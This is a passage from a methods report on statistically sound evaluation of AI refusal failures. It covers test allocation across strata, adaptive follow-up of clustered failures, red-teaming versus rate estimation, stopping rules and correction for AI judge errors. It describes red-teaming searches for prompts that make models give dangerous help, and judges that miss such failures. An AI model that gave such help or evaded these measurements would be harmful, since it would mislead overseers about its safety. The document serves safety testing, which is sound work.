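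This error also makes models look safer than they are. If a pilot happens to find too many failures, the stratum gets more prompts, which correct the estimate, but if it finds none, the estimate stays at zero. For a stratum with a true rate of 10 percent and a large second round, the estimate would average only about 6.5 percent over many repetitions.

Experimental economists face the same problem when they use a pilot to decide how to divide participants between a treatment and a control group. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, showed that the naive rule can do worse than an even split, however large the main experiment is. For normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 people, it does worse whenever one group's standard deviation is between 0.70 and 1.43 times the other's. With a pilot of 50, the range narrows to 0.81 to 1.23.

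Cai and Rafi also found that the naive rule needs larger pilots when outcomes have high kurtosis, meaning that rare extreme values account for much of the variance. Refusal failures are an extreme case, since a pass-or-fail result with a 1 percent failure rate has a kurtosis of about 98, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

Their remedy is to move the allocation back towards an even split. For strata, a simple equivalent is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each stratum's pilot results before applying the formula. The pilot results above would then give about 1,774, 138, 62 and 27 prompts, which is nearly the proportional split. This is sensible, because 40 pilot prompts are too few to justify a larger departure from it.

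Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, makes this caution more precise by putting a confidence interval around each group's standard deviation. When there are two groups, the method uses the midpoints of these intervals in Neyman's formula. After a small pilot, the intervals are wide and their midpoints similar, so the split stays nearly even, but it moves towards the Neyman allocation as the pilot grows.

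Yamin tested the method in simulations based on four field experiments. With a pilot of 30, the naive rule's average loss of precision was infinite in six of nine cases, because it sometimes assigned nobody to a group. The cautious rule was never more than 0.09 percentage points worse than the non-adaptive split. In a stratified design with a pilot of 500, it achieved 47 percent of the possible gain, compared with 31 percent for the naive rule.

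Yamin also suggests a pilot of roughly n^(2/3) observations for a total budget of n. For 2,000 prompts that is about 160, or 40 per stratum if divided equally. The result is for experiments with two groups, so it is only a rough guide here. Even with a larger pilot, a cautious rule is still needed, because 40 prompts on well-known dangers would show no failures two times out of three.

### Updating the allocation during the test

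An evaluator can reconsider the split after every answer instead of fixing it after one pilot. One more prompt in stratum h lowers the variance of the estimated overall rate by Wₕ²Sₕ²/(nₕ(nₕ + 1)). In the illustration, under proportional allocation, another prompt on obscure chemistry would lower the variance about 16 times as much as another on well-known dangers. If the evaluator knew the standard deviations, always adding the next prompt to the stratum with the largest reduction would lead to the best possible allocation.

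Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, adapt this rule to unknown standard deviations:

1. Run a few tests in every stratum, at least two in each.
2. For each stratum, work out which values of the variance are plausible, given the results so far and a starting guess.
3. Draw one plausible value at random for each stratum and use it to calculate the reduction from one more test.
4. Test the stratum with the largest reduction, then repeat from step 2.

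The random draw keeps a stratum from being dropped because its first few tests found no failures. After so few tests, the range of plausible values is wide, so the draw will sometimes give that stratum a high variance, and it will get another test. This general approach is called Thompson sampling.

Morikawa and colleagues tested the method on an artificial population with five strata, whose error rates ranged from 2 percent in the largest stratum to 35 percent in the smallest. Its mean squared error was between 0.99 and 1.14 times that of a Neyman allocation based on the true standard deviations. The ratio was between 1.36 and 1.49 for equal allocation, between 3.8 and 37.9 for a naive two-stage pilot, and between 4.7 and 78.8 for a naive rule that updated after every test.

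They also measured how often a text classifier made mistakes on a set of real online comments. With 2,000 labels, the ideal allocation gave 703 to the stratum where the classifier was least confident. TS-Neyman gave it 695, and the naive updating rule gave it 1,506. The naive rule's error was 1.8 times the ideal allocation's with 100 labels and 33.6 times with 2,000, because it kept putting extra labels in the wrong strata.

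TS-Neyman can still leave small strata with too few tests, because it is designed to approach the Neyman allocation. In the artificial population, the smallest stratum had the highest error rate but only 1 percent of the cases, and the ideal allocation would give it about 47 of 2,000 tests. Morikawa and colleagues recommend combining the method with a minimum number of tests per stratum when some groups matter for safety or fairness. The method only moves tests between existing strata, so following up a failure by testing related topics requires a different design.

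Another approach is to use a smaller model to guess the standard deviations before testing the target model. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller model ten times on every question in a pool. They put questions on which all ten answers agreed into one stratum and divided the rest into four more according to how much the answers varied in meaning. They gave more of the budget to strata where the smaller model was less consistent.

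To keep the split cautious, the rule adds 0.75 to each estimated standard deviation. A standard deviation for pass-or-fail results cannot exceed 0.5, so no stratum gets more than about 1.7 times the sampling rate of another. The target model's own answers don't influence the split, so the estimate avoids the kind of bias that a pilot can cause.

On four sets of academic and visual questions, the method needed an average of 22.9 percent fewer expert labels than simple random sampling to reach the same precision. In one comparison, its mean squared error was 83.7 percent of a simple random sample's. The figure was 91.4 percent for proportional allocation, 90.9 percent for equal allocation, and 86.3 percent for allocation by the square root of stratum size. Neyman allocation using the true standard deviations reached 82.8 percent, so better allocation could have reduced the method's error only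 slightly further.

All of these questions had answers that a program could check, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended answers are harder. Safety tests add another difficulty, because the small model may lack any information about an obscure hazard. It could give ten equally useless answers to a request on which the larger model sometimes gives dangerous help. The method would then put that request in the stratum that seems to need the fewest tests. An older model similar to the larger one in size and training would probably be a better guide.

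### When the result has to settle a decision

All these methods are designed to estimate a rate precisely, but an evaluator may only need to know whether a new model is better or worse than the old one. The evaluator can then stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) shows that the design with the least variance can take much longer to reach that point than the fastest design.

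In a method called SOLD, an AI judge predicts for every prompt whether the old model, the new model, both or neither answered correctly. People then label selected prompts one at a time to correct the judge's errors. SOLD tests whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance, and keeps the chance of a wrong decision at or below a chosen level. Like the upper bound for unknown failures described earlier, it represents the evidence as a gambler's money, which must grow past a threshold before the evaluator can draw a conclusion.

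Neyman allocation saves labels by rarely checking prompts on which the judge is confident. But each correction is weighted by the inverse of the prompt's chance of selection, so a confident mistake would get a very large weight if it were sampled. A betting-based test must keep its wealth from going negative even then, so every bet has to be small, and evidence accumulates slowly even if the judge never makes such a mistake.

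In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the judge is 99 percent sure that only the new model answered one prompt correctly, and is undecided about a second. Neyman allocation selects the first prompt for labeling about a sixth as often as the second, even though the first limits the size of the bets about eleven times as much. SOLD instead sets a minimum chance of selecting each prompt, in proportion to how far the true result could fall below the judge's prediction.

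Neyman allocation needed 6.49 times as many labels as SOLD on average across 40 simulated settings, and 9.47 times as many on MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions. In the hardest simulated setting, the number of labels it needed rose as the judge improved, from 1,426 with a judge that was 93.3 percent accurate to 2,743 with one that was 99.9 percent accurate.

Choosing prompts uniformly at random and using the judge only to correct the estimate did far better than Neyman allocation. This method needed 1.16 times as many labels as SOLD in the simulations and 1.36 times as many on MMLU-Pro. It is a good and much simpler alternative for an evaluator who doesn't want to implement SOLD.

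Neyman's result still holds for a fixed budget and a single average, and the experiments measured accuracy rather than refusal failures. But the same danger arises when an AI judge screens answers on obscure topics and experts check only some of them. If the judge rates nearly all the answers safe with high confidence, a design that minimizes variance will send very few of those answers to the experts. An evaluator deciding whether to release the model should therefore set a minimum rate of expert checks for answers the judge is confident are safe, especially on topics where a missed failure could do the most harm.

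## Extending the sample where failures appear

The allocation rules so far only move tests between strata that the evaluator defined in advance, but failures can also cluster in ways that nobody predicted. If a model gives dangerous help with one little-known compound, an evaluator will want to try related compounds next. This finds more failures, but the raw failure rate then overestimates the true rate because the sample includes too many topics similar to those where the model has already failed.

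Adaptive cluster sampling allows this kind of follow-up and then corrects the rate. Thompson (1989), in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, developed it for populations such as rare birds and mineral deposits. It has five steps:

1. Decide which units in the frame are neighbours, and which result will trigger a follow-up.
2. Draw a simple random sample.
3. Add all the neighbours of every sampled unit that shows the trait.
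4. If any of those neighbours show it, add their neighbours too, and continue until no new ones appear.
5. Weight each result by the inverse of its inclusion probability.

Thompson calls a group of linked units that all show the trait a network. Drawing any one of them adds all the others to the sample, so they all have the same inclusion probability. For a network of m units in a frame of N units, with a first sample of n units, this probability is 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

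### A worked example

Suppose a frame has 100 topics. The model always fails on five neighbouring topics and never on the rest, so the true failure rate is 5 percent. The evaluator draws ten topics at random. If one is in the failing group, the evaluator adds the other four, and the raw failure rate is 5 in 14, or 36 percent.

The chance that ten random topics miss all five topics in the group is (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96), or 0.584. The group's inclusion probability is therefore 0.416, and each failing topic has a weight of 1/0.416, or about 2.4. Together the five count as 12 topics out of 100, so the corrected estimate is 12 percent. If the first sample misses the group, the estimate is zero.

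Over repeated samples, the corrected estimate averages 5 percent (0.416 × 12), which is the true rate, while the raw rate averages about 15 percent. But each corrected estimate is either 0 or 12 percent, so no single one is close to the true rate.

The corrected estimate has a standard deviation of 5.9 points, compared with 6.6 for a plain sample of ten topics. Most of this small gain comes from testing more topics. The adaptive design tests 11.6 on average, and a plain sample of that size would have a standard deviation of about 6.1 points.

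The example also omits what Thompson calls edge units, which are neighbours that do not show the trait. The evaluator must test them to find where the group ends, but the corrected estimate excludes them unless they were in the first sample. If the failing group had four edge topics, the design would test 13.1 topics on average. A plain sample of that size would have a standard deviation of 5.6 points, which is lower than the adaptive design's. The follow-up does reliably provide a list of the topics that need fixing.

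### What counts as a neighbouring topic

Neighbours can be defined by relationships other than physical distance. In *Adaptive Sampling in Behavioral Surveys*, Thompson suggests treating siblings or close social contacts as neighbours in a survey of a rare disease. Hazard topics could be neighbours if they belong to the same chemical class, appear in the same section of a regulation or involve the same equipment. Software could also identify neighbours by measuring how similar the topics' descriptions are in meaning.

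The relation between topics has to be symmetric, so that if topic A leads to topic B, B also leads to A. Adding the five most similar topics breaks this requirement, because B can be among the five closest to A without A being among the five closest to B. Adding every topic above a fixed level of similarity satisfies the requirement.

A simpler option is to treat all units in a stratum as neighbours. *Adaptive and unequal probability survey designs for environmental management* (Brown, Salehi and colleagues, 2011) describes a buttercup survey that did this. The site had 12 strata of 25 plots each, and the researchers first sampled three plots per stratum. They found buttercups in three strata and surveyed all the remaining plots in those strata, bringing the total to 102 of the 300 plots.

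The evaluator has to fix the neighbours and the trigger before testing. The figure of 0.416 depends on knowing that any one of the five topics would have led to the other four. If the evaluator follows hunches after seeing a failure, nobody can know where a different first failure would have led or calculate the inclusion probabilities. An evaluator who is running out of money can still make the trigger stricter, or drop the follow-up, in untested strata. Thompson shows that each stratum's estimate remains unbiased.

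The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory guide *Adaptive Cluster Sampling for Estimating a Mean* notes that the ordinary average of the first sample alone is also unbiased, so an evaluator who has broken the follow-up rule can still use it as a valid estimate.

### When following failures improves the estimate

Thompson compared adaptive and plain sampling on three artificial maps of 400 squares. The table shows the variance of the adaptive estimate divided by the variance of the estimate from a plain random sample with the same expected number of squares. A ratio below 1 means the adaptive estimate was more precise.

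| What the survey records | 10 starting squares | 50 starting squares | 200 starting squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects, in two tight clusters | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Number of objects, in looser clusters | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Only whether objects are present, in looser clusters | 1.72 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

A test with one pass-or-fail result per topic resembles the bottom row, where the adaptive design needs a first sample of about an eighth of the frame to do as well as a non-adaptive one. Adaptive sampling helps most when results vary greatly within a network, but pass-or-fail results within a network are all the same. An evaluator could run 20 requests on each topic and count the failures, which would bring the test closer to the upper rows. The gain would probably still be smaller than Thompson's, because the counts couldn't exceed 20, while his tight clusters have squares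 with more than 80 objects next to squares with one or two.

Real populations are often less suited to adaptive sampling than these maps. *Can Adaptive Cluster Sampling Improve Ontario Mussel Species at Risk Monitoring?* (Reid, LeBaron and Morris, 2018) simulated surveys at two river sites and compared the results with complete counts of the mussels there. For all eight species, adaptive sampling was less accurate and less efficient than simple random or systematic sampling. The species tended not to be both rare and clustered.

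Detection errors also reduce the benefit. *Effect of imperfect detectability on adaptive and conventional sampling* (Smith, 2010) simulated mussel surveys and found that adaptive sampling became less efficient as surveyors missed more animals. A judge that misses refusal failures would have a similar effect, because each missed failure can end a follow-up too early.

If the evaluator can predict where failures will cluster, ordinary stratification is usually better, because its cost is known in advance and it wastes no tests on edge topics. Adaptive cluster sampling suits failures that are rare, tightly grouped and hard to predict. It also makes more sense when related tests are cheap, for example because the evaluator has already hired an expert in that field. Brown and colleagues recommend a demanding trigger and small neighbourhoods, so that the final sample is not much larger than the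 first.

### Three simpler designs

Waksberg (1978) developed a related method for telephone surveys, because only about 20 percent of the possible numbers in existing US exchanges belonged to households. Kalton and Anderson explain how to adapt it to rare populations. For refusal failures, it would work as follows:

1. Draw a topic with probability proportional to its number of possible requests, and test one of those requests at random.
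2. If the model refuses, drop the topic and draw again.
3. If the model fails, keep testing random requests on that topic until K more failures appear.
4. Repeat until enough topics have been accepted.

This procedure gives every failure in the frame the same chance of being selected. Suppose the frame has N requests, and the model fails on M of those about one topic. Each draw has an M/N chance of selecting and accepting that topic, and each failure on it then has a (K + 1)/M chance of being in the sample. The product is (K + 1)/N, so M cancels out and the evaluator doesn't need to know it.

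Suppose there are 1,000 topics with 50 possible requests each. In 50 of the topics, the model fails on 20 requests, and it never fails in the others, so the overall failure rate is 2 percent. A simple random sample would need about 2,500 tests to find 50 failures. With K = 9, Waksberg's method needs about 50 tests to find each accepted topic and about 22 more to find nine more failures in it. It would find 50 failures in about 360 tests, but they would come from at most five topics.

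An evaluator can use a collection like this to estimate what share of failures are severe or involve a particular type of help. The failure rate itself has to be estimated from the first test on each topic drawn, because the evaluator set the number of failures in the collection in advance. Perneger, Myers and colleagues (1993) point out in *Effectiveness of the Waksberg Telephone Sampling Method* that this first stage is equivalent to simple random sampling.

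The method works badly when an accepted topic has too few failures to fill its quota. If the model fails on only three of a topic's 50 requests, the evaluator will test all 50 and still need weights to correct for the shortfall. *Avoiding sequential sampling with random digit dialing* (Brick and Waksberg, 1991) describes a version that drops the sequential quota but always requires weights.

Adaptive two-stage sequential sampling, which Brown, Salehi and colleagues (2008) introduced in *An adaptive two-stage sequential design for sampling rare and clustered populations*, does not require the evaluator to define neighbouring topics. The evaluator selects some groups of topics, runs a first sample in each, and then adds d random tests to a group for every failure in its first sample. With ten first tests per group and d = 5, a group with three failures gets 15 more tests, and no group needs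 more than 60 in total. The drawback, according to *Adaptive rectangular sampling*, is that the extra tests are spread across the whole group instead of following the cluster.

Pooling the two rounds would make the model look too safe, for the same reason as with small pilots. In a group with a true failure rate of 10 percent, the pooled rate in this example would average about 8 percent. *Two-stage sequential sampling* (Salehi and Smith, 2005) had already provided estimators for an earlier version of the design. In the paper's simulations, that version was more efficient than conventional sampling in nearly all cases, including with yes-or-no data.

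In another design from the same researchers, the evaluator leaves a group after a set number of tests without a failure, but continues if failures appear. Salehi and Smith (2021), in *Adaptive two-stage inverse sampling design to estimate density, abundance, and occupancy*, found that this design was efficient for yes-or-no data, whereas a two-stage form of adaptive cluster sampling was not. These simpler designs therefore look more promising than Thompson's original for pass-or-fail safety tests.

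### Finding failures and estimating rates

Most red-teamers use their judgment to choose each prompt after seeing the answer to the last one, rather than following any of these designs. Automated search tools do something similar. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) calls this task falsification, which means finding an input that makes a system break a rule, and treats it as separate from estimating the probability of failure.

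Suppose a sampling frame has 10,000 requests and the model fails on 50 of them, a rate of 0.5 percent. A skilled red-teamer finds 40 of these failures in 200 attempts, a success rate of 20 percent, which is 40 times the model's failure rate. A less skilled person would have a lower success rate on the same model. As with hand-written test sets, weights can't correct the red-teamer's rate because the selection probabilities are unknown.

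A search can also miss whole groups of failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. Forty failures found by a search could all be variations on one topic. A search is still valuable without a failure rate because red-teaming often serves as proof that a problem exists, as Chouldechova and colleagues note.

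One sound way to combine search with random sampling is to use the search to define strata. If most failures it finds involve outdated technical names, the evaluator can divide the frame into requests with and without such names, then draw a fresh random sample from each part. The evaluator must leave the search results out of the estimate, because the division was chosen to fit them.

The evaluator can also treat the known failures as a separate stratum. In the example, the 40 failures make up 0.4 percent of the frame, so the failure rate is at least that high if the model answers each request the same way every time. The evaluator then tests a random sample of 500 from the other 9,960 requests. If none fail, the upper bound on the failure rate for those requests is about 0.6 percent, which puts the rate for the whole frame between 0.4 and about 1.0 percent.

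The evaluator can also use earlier results to adjust the probabilities of selection, as long as each test is still drawn at random. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, multiplies each result by q/π, where q is the stratum's share of the target population and π is the current probability of sampling from it. If obscure chemistry makes up 2 percent of requests but gets 40 percent of the tests, each failure there counts as 0.05. A failure on well-known dangers counts as 4.5 if they make up 90 percent of requests but get 20 percent of the tests. The average of these weighted results is unbiased even if π changes after every test, as long as the evaluator sets π before seeing the next result and never lets it drop to zero for a relevant stratum.

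Some new methods are meant only for finding failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses early results and similarities between prompts to choose which prompts should get more attempts, without first estimating each one's failure probability. Its output is a good guide to where to look for failures, but it doesn't estimate how often a model fails.

### Deciding when to stop

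Letting the results determine when to stop testing can bias the estimated failure rate, even when every request is random. If a model's true failure rate is 2 percent, an evaluator who stops at the first failure and reports one failure in n tests will report a rate of about 8 percent on average. For an evaluator who plans to stop at the k-th failure, with k at least 2, the unbiased estimate is (k − 1)/(n − 1).

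Upper bounds have a similar problem. An ordinary 95 percent bound falls below 1 percent after 299 tests with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. Suppose an evaluator checks after every test and approves the model as soon as the bound is below 1 percent. If the true rate is exactly 1 percent, the chance of approval within 628 tests is about 9 percent, not 5, because the model has three chances to pass instead of one.

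The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds, one for each look, with at least a 95 percent chance that all of them are correct. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how AI models work internally, gives a simple version. It divides the allowed error δ among all possible looks, with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) for the look after n tests, where π is the usual constant. The bound at that look is the observed rate plus √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)).

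This formula is easy to use but far too cautious when failures are rare. The betting method described earlier for new kinds of failure works much better. The table compares upper bounds after 1,000 tests, with a constant bet of λ = 0.5 for the betting method.

| Failures in 1,000 tests | Ordinary bound, one planned look | Betting bound, any number of looks | Simple formula, any number of looks |
|---|---|---|---|
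| 0 | 0.30% | 0.60% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 0.74% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 1.05% | 1.29% | 10.0% |

An evaluator who needs to look at the results only a few times needs neither method. With five planned looks, using a 99 percent bound each time keeps the total chance of error at or below 5 percent. If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.46 percent.

For the bounds on 24 separate strata to be valid together with 95 percent confidence, each stratum needs about twice as many failure-free tests as it would for a single bound. Hait calculates that combining separate bounds from J equal strata gives an overall bound at least √J times as wide as a single pooled bound, or about five times as wide for 24 strata. An evaluator who wants both stratum and overall bounds should calculate the overall bound directly from the pooled results.

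Choosing tests adaptively doesn't always make these bounds shrink faster. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used predictions from older models to choose which questions to ask a new one. In their simulations, uniform random selection sometimes beat the adaptive rules. Giving some questions a very low chance of selection slowed their betting method, as it had slowed Neyman allocation in the tests of SOLD.

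Bayesian methods start with a range of plausible failure rates and update it after each test. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that the result is valid whatever stopping rule the evaluator uses, because it depends only on the data and the starting assumptions. But the paper warns that choosing items adaptively can violate those assumptions. Testing the neighbours of a failed topic is a form of adaptive choice, so the evaluator should either use a statistical model that allows related topics to fail together or decide when to stop using the random sample alone.

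## Judging answers in unfamiliar technical fields

Every estimated failure rate depends on the judge's verdicts, but the judge may lack the knowledge to assess answers on an obscure topic correctly. It can miss a dangerous answer because the wording doesn't sound alarming, or flag an answer that sounds expert but would never work.

Automated judges make more mistakes in some fields than in others. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared an automated judge with human labels on 600 answers to requests about weapons and cyberattacks. The judge missed 33 percent of the refusal failures in biology (95 percent interval 23 to 46 percent) and 11 percent in cybersecurity (5 to 24 percent). The intervals barely overlap, so the judge probably misses more in biology. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that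 language models judge explicit harms such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

False alarms can be just as serious. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful and considered only 1,437 (22 percent) harmful. Many of the answers came from attacks that can garble a model's output, so an ordinary test would probably produce fewer false alarms. Adding more judges may not help, because the study's four other judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously.

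### What "not harmful" can mean

A yes-or-no verdict puts very different answers in the same group. The table separates them.

| Answer | Is it a refusal failure? | What it suggests about the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No | It worked |
| Harmless answer, such as general background | No | It may have worked, or the model may have missed the point |
| Failure to understand the question | No | Nothing, since a more capable model might have helped |
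| Partial help | Depends on where the policy draws the line | It worked partly at best |
| Confident nonsense | Depends on whether the policy covers failed attempts to help | It failed, but the instructions would not work |

Partial help causes many of the disputes. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 answers and settled their disagreements, but they still considered only 132 clearly safe or clearly harmful. (The sample deliberately included many answers on which automated judges disagreed, so the share of unclear answers would be lower in an ordinary test.)

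A weak model can look safe because it fails to understand. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested models that could fetch web pages. In one part of the study, the models received a harmful request in English and a translated web page, and had to answer in the page's language. An audit of the answers there covered 200 in Chinese and Hindi that a judge had labelled non-harmful, all from four small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

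Only 40 percent of the 200 answers were real refusals. Another 51.5 percent cited language difficulties or were unusable, and the remaining 8.5 percent looked at least partly harmful after all. In Igbo and Swahili, 17.9 percent were refusals. For commercial models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, refusals made up 77 to 91 percent of the non-harmful answers in each of the four languages.

These figures are approximate because a model sorted the answers and nobody checked its labels. Some vague answers might also have been deliberate attempts to withhold help. If none of those count as failures to answer, the 51.5 percent falls to 34.5 percent.

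Specialist vocabulary could confuse a model the way an unfamiliar language can, though this study did not test that. Suppose a model misunderstands 50 of 100 obscure requests, refuses 40 and gives dangerous help with ten. Its failure rate is 10 percent overall but 20 percent on the requests it understood. A later model that was equally cautious but understood all 100 requests would give dangerous help with 20 of them.

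An evaluator can check whether a model understood a request by asking it to summarize the request. When Nawal and colleagues did this, the small models they tested correctly identified the harmful goal in 99.2 percent of English requests, but in only 10 to 48 percent of requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

### Scoring harm in parts

SciHazard, the benchmark covering 12 disciplines, replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score:

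S = H × R × (E + N) / 8

- H is the severity of the hazard in the question, from 1 to 5.
- R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it does not.
- E, for executability, runs from 1 to 4 and measures how close the answer comes to a complete, workable procedure.
- N, for net-new risk, also runs from 1 to 4 and measures how much the answer adds to what someone could easily find in public.

For example, a fairly complete answer (E = 3) that adds little to public sources (N = 2), on a question of severity 4, scores 4 × 1 × 5/8 = 2.5.

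A judge model sets E by using web searches and specialist databases to write a checklist of ten things a workable answer would need, then comparing the answer with the checklist. It sets N by picking out up to ten technical claims from the answer, searching for each one, and considering how hard it would be to find the claims and put them together. These searches mean the judge doesn't have to rely only on its own knowledge of the field.

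Human experts also agree more when they score these parts separately. Li and colleagues had three specialists score each of 173 answers, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.57 for a single overall harm rating, 0.81 for executability and 0.77 for net-new risk. It reached 0.83 for the combined score, though some of that agreement may come from the severity level, which the specialists did not set.

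SciHazard's scoring method can detect some answers that sound confident but are wrong. Li and colleagues tested this by changing critical values in answers to 200 harmful questions so that the procedures would no longer work. The SciHazard score fell by 27 percent on average, while scores from judges that gave one overall rating barely changed. Adding safety warnings without changing the harmful content lowered the SciHazard score by only 4 percent, but lowered the StrongREJECT score by 54 percent.

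The score can also show differences that refusal rates don't. OpenAI's o3 refused 82.2 percent of the hazardous questions, while GPT-5.4 refused only 18.8 percent. But when the models answered, o3's help was more useful to an attacker, averaging 3.37 compared with 1.78 for GPT-5.4. Because o3 gave dangerous help less often, it still had the lower, safer average when refusals were counted as zeros, 0.60 compared with 1.44.

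The score isn't a failure rate, because a useless answer that isn't a refusal still gets a quarter of the severity level, or 1.25 for the most severe questions. To calculate a failure rate, the evaluator has to decide in advance which values of E and N count as forbidden help. An evaluator who later weights the results by severity should leave H out of the score, or severity will count twice.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

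If the judge gives only a yes-or-no verdict, two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of real refusal failures that it flags. Specificity is the share of all other answers that it correctly leaves unflagged. If the true failure rate is r, the judge flags this share of answers:

p = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen turned this around to correct the results of medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same formula to AI judges:

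r = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1 percent, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are failures, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 198 of the other 9,900. The measured failure rate is therefore 2.88 percent, and fewer than a third of the flagged answers are real failures. Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity recovers the true rate: (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88 = 0.01.

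The same judge would produce a nearly correct estimate of 19.6 percent for a stratum with a true rate of 20 percent. Judge error therefore makes strata look more alike than they are. Here, a 20-fold difference between obscure and well-known topics would appear to be less than sevenfold.

When failures are rare, the correction works only if the evaluator knows the specificity very precisely. If specificity could be anywhere from 97 to 99 percent, the corrected estimate runs from 0 to 2.1 percent. At 97 percent the formula gives a slightly negative number, which evaluators usually report as zero. Sensitivity matters much less here, since a range of 80 to 100 percent would move the estimate only between 0.9 and 1.1 percent.

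The formula also can't correct for missed failures when the judge flags nothing, because the corrected rate is then zero or below, whatever the judge's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a set of conversations in which the judge found no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23.

### Checking the judge in each stratum

A judge's sensitivity and specificity measured in one field may be quite wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect judge has a J of 1 and one whose verdicts carry no information has a J of 0. When one judge marked two models' answers, J was 0.64 for one model and 0.67 for the other in mathematics, but 0.18 and 0.53 in biology. J is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula,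 so a low value magnifies every other error. These tests were of correctness, but safety judges could easily vary as much.

The evaluator should therefore check the judge separately in each stratum:

1. Draw random samples of both flagged and unflagged answers.
2. Hide the judge's verdict and the name of the model.
3. Have two experts in the field label each answer independently, using the developer's written policy.
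4. Ask another expert to settle the disagreements, and report how common they were.
5. Weight the labels by how many answers each one represents, then calculate sensitivity and specificity.

The last step matters because flagged answers are rare and the evaluator will usually oversample them. In the illustration, a sample of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged answers would typically include 69 false alarms and 100 correctly cleared answers. Without weights, specificity would appear to be 59 percent. Weighting each flagged answer by about 3 and each unflagged answer by about 97 brings the estimate back to 98 percent.

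Hiding the judge's verdict from the experts keeps it from influencing their labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that displaying the judge's verdict on its labelling form pulled labels towards that verdict.

Timm and colleagues had people relabel all 84 answers on which the judge and the original labeller disagreed, without showing them either verdict. This changed 18 of the original labels and lowered the judge's overall miss rate from 28.5 to 23.6 percent. But rechecking just the disagreements can only make the judge look better, because it leaves out cases where the judge and the labeller made the same mistake. Having two people label a random sample avoids this problem, and Timm and colleagues also did this for a fifth of the answers.

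Sensitivity is hard to measure on the safest models because they fail so rarely. After the relabelling, two of the four models that Timm and colleagues checked had no failures. Even 30 failures give an imprecise estimate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives an example in which a classifier that catches 88 percent of 30 cases could plausibly have a true sensitivity from 72 to 96 percent. An evaluator can use failures from weaker models, but Fiedler's results show that the judge may not handle different models' answers equally well.

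Narrowing an estimate of specificity to between 97 and 99 percent takes about 750 expert labels on answers that are not failures, or 18,000 to do so in each of 24 strata. With too few labels, the correction can make the estimated failure rate less accurate. In the study of recommenders, one group's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero.

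Experts in obscure fields are also scarce, and their work is slow. The SciHazard specialists took an average of 1.47 hours to annotate an answer, and each of two rounds of review took another 0.62 hours. At 2.7 hours per answer, 200 labels would take about 540 hours. A simple yes-or-no label should be quicker, but few evaluators could collect thousands of them in every stratum.

### Combining a few expert labels with many machine labels

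In prediction-powered inference, the judge grades every answer and experts grade a random sample. The evaluator measures how much the judge overstates or understates the failure rate in that sample, relative to the experts, and corrects the judge's rate for all the answers by that amount. For example, if the judge marks 3 percent of all answers as failures, and in the sample it marks 4 percent while the experts mark 2 percent, the estimate is 3 − (4 − 2) = 1 percent. This method doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

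A refinement called PPI++ starts with the experts' rate and adjusts it by λ times the difference between the judge's rate on all the answers and its rate in the sample. The evaluator chooses λ to minimize the variance, so an unreliable judge has less influence. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for these methods. The table applies them to the judge in the illustration, with 200 random expert labels and a very large number of machine labels.

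| Method | Standard error at a true rate of 20% | Standard error at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 2.8 points | 0.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.3 points | 1.0 points |
| PPI++ | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |

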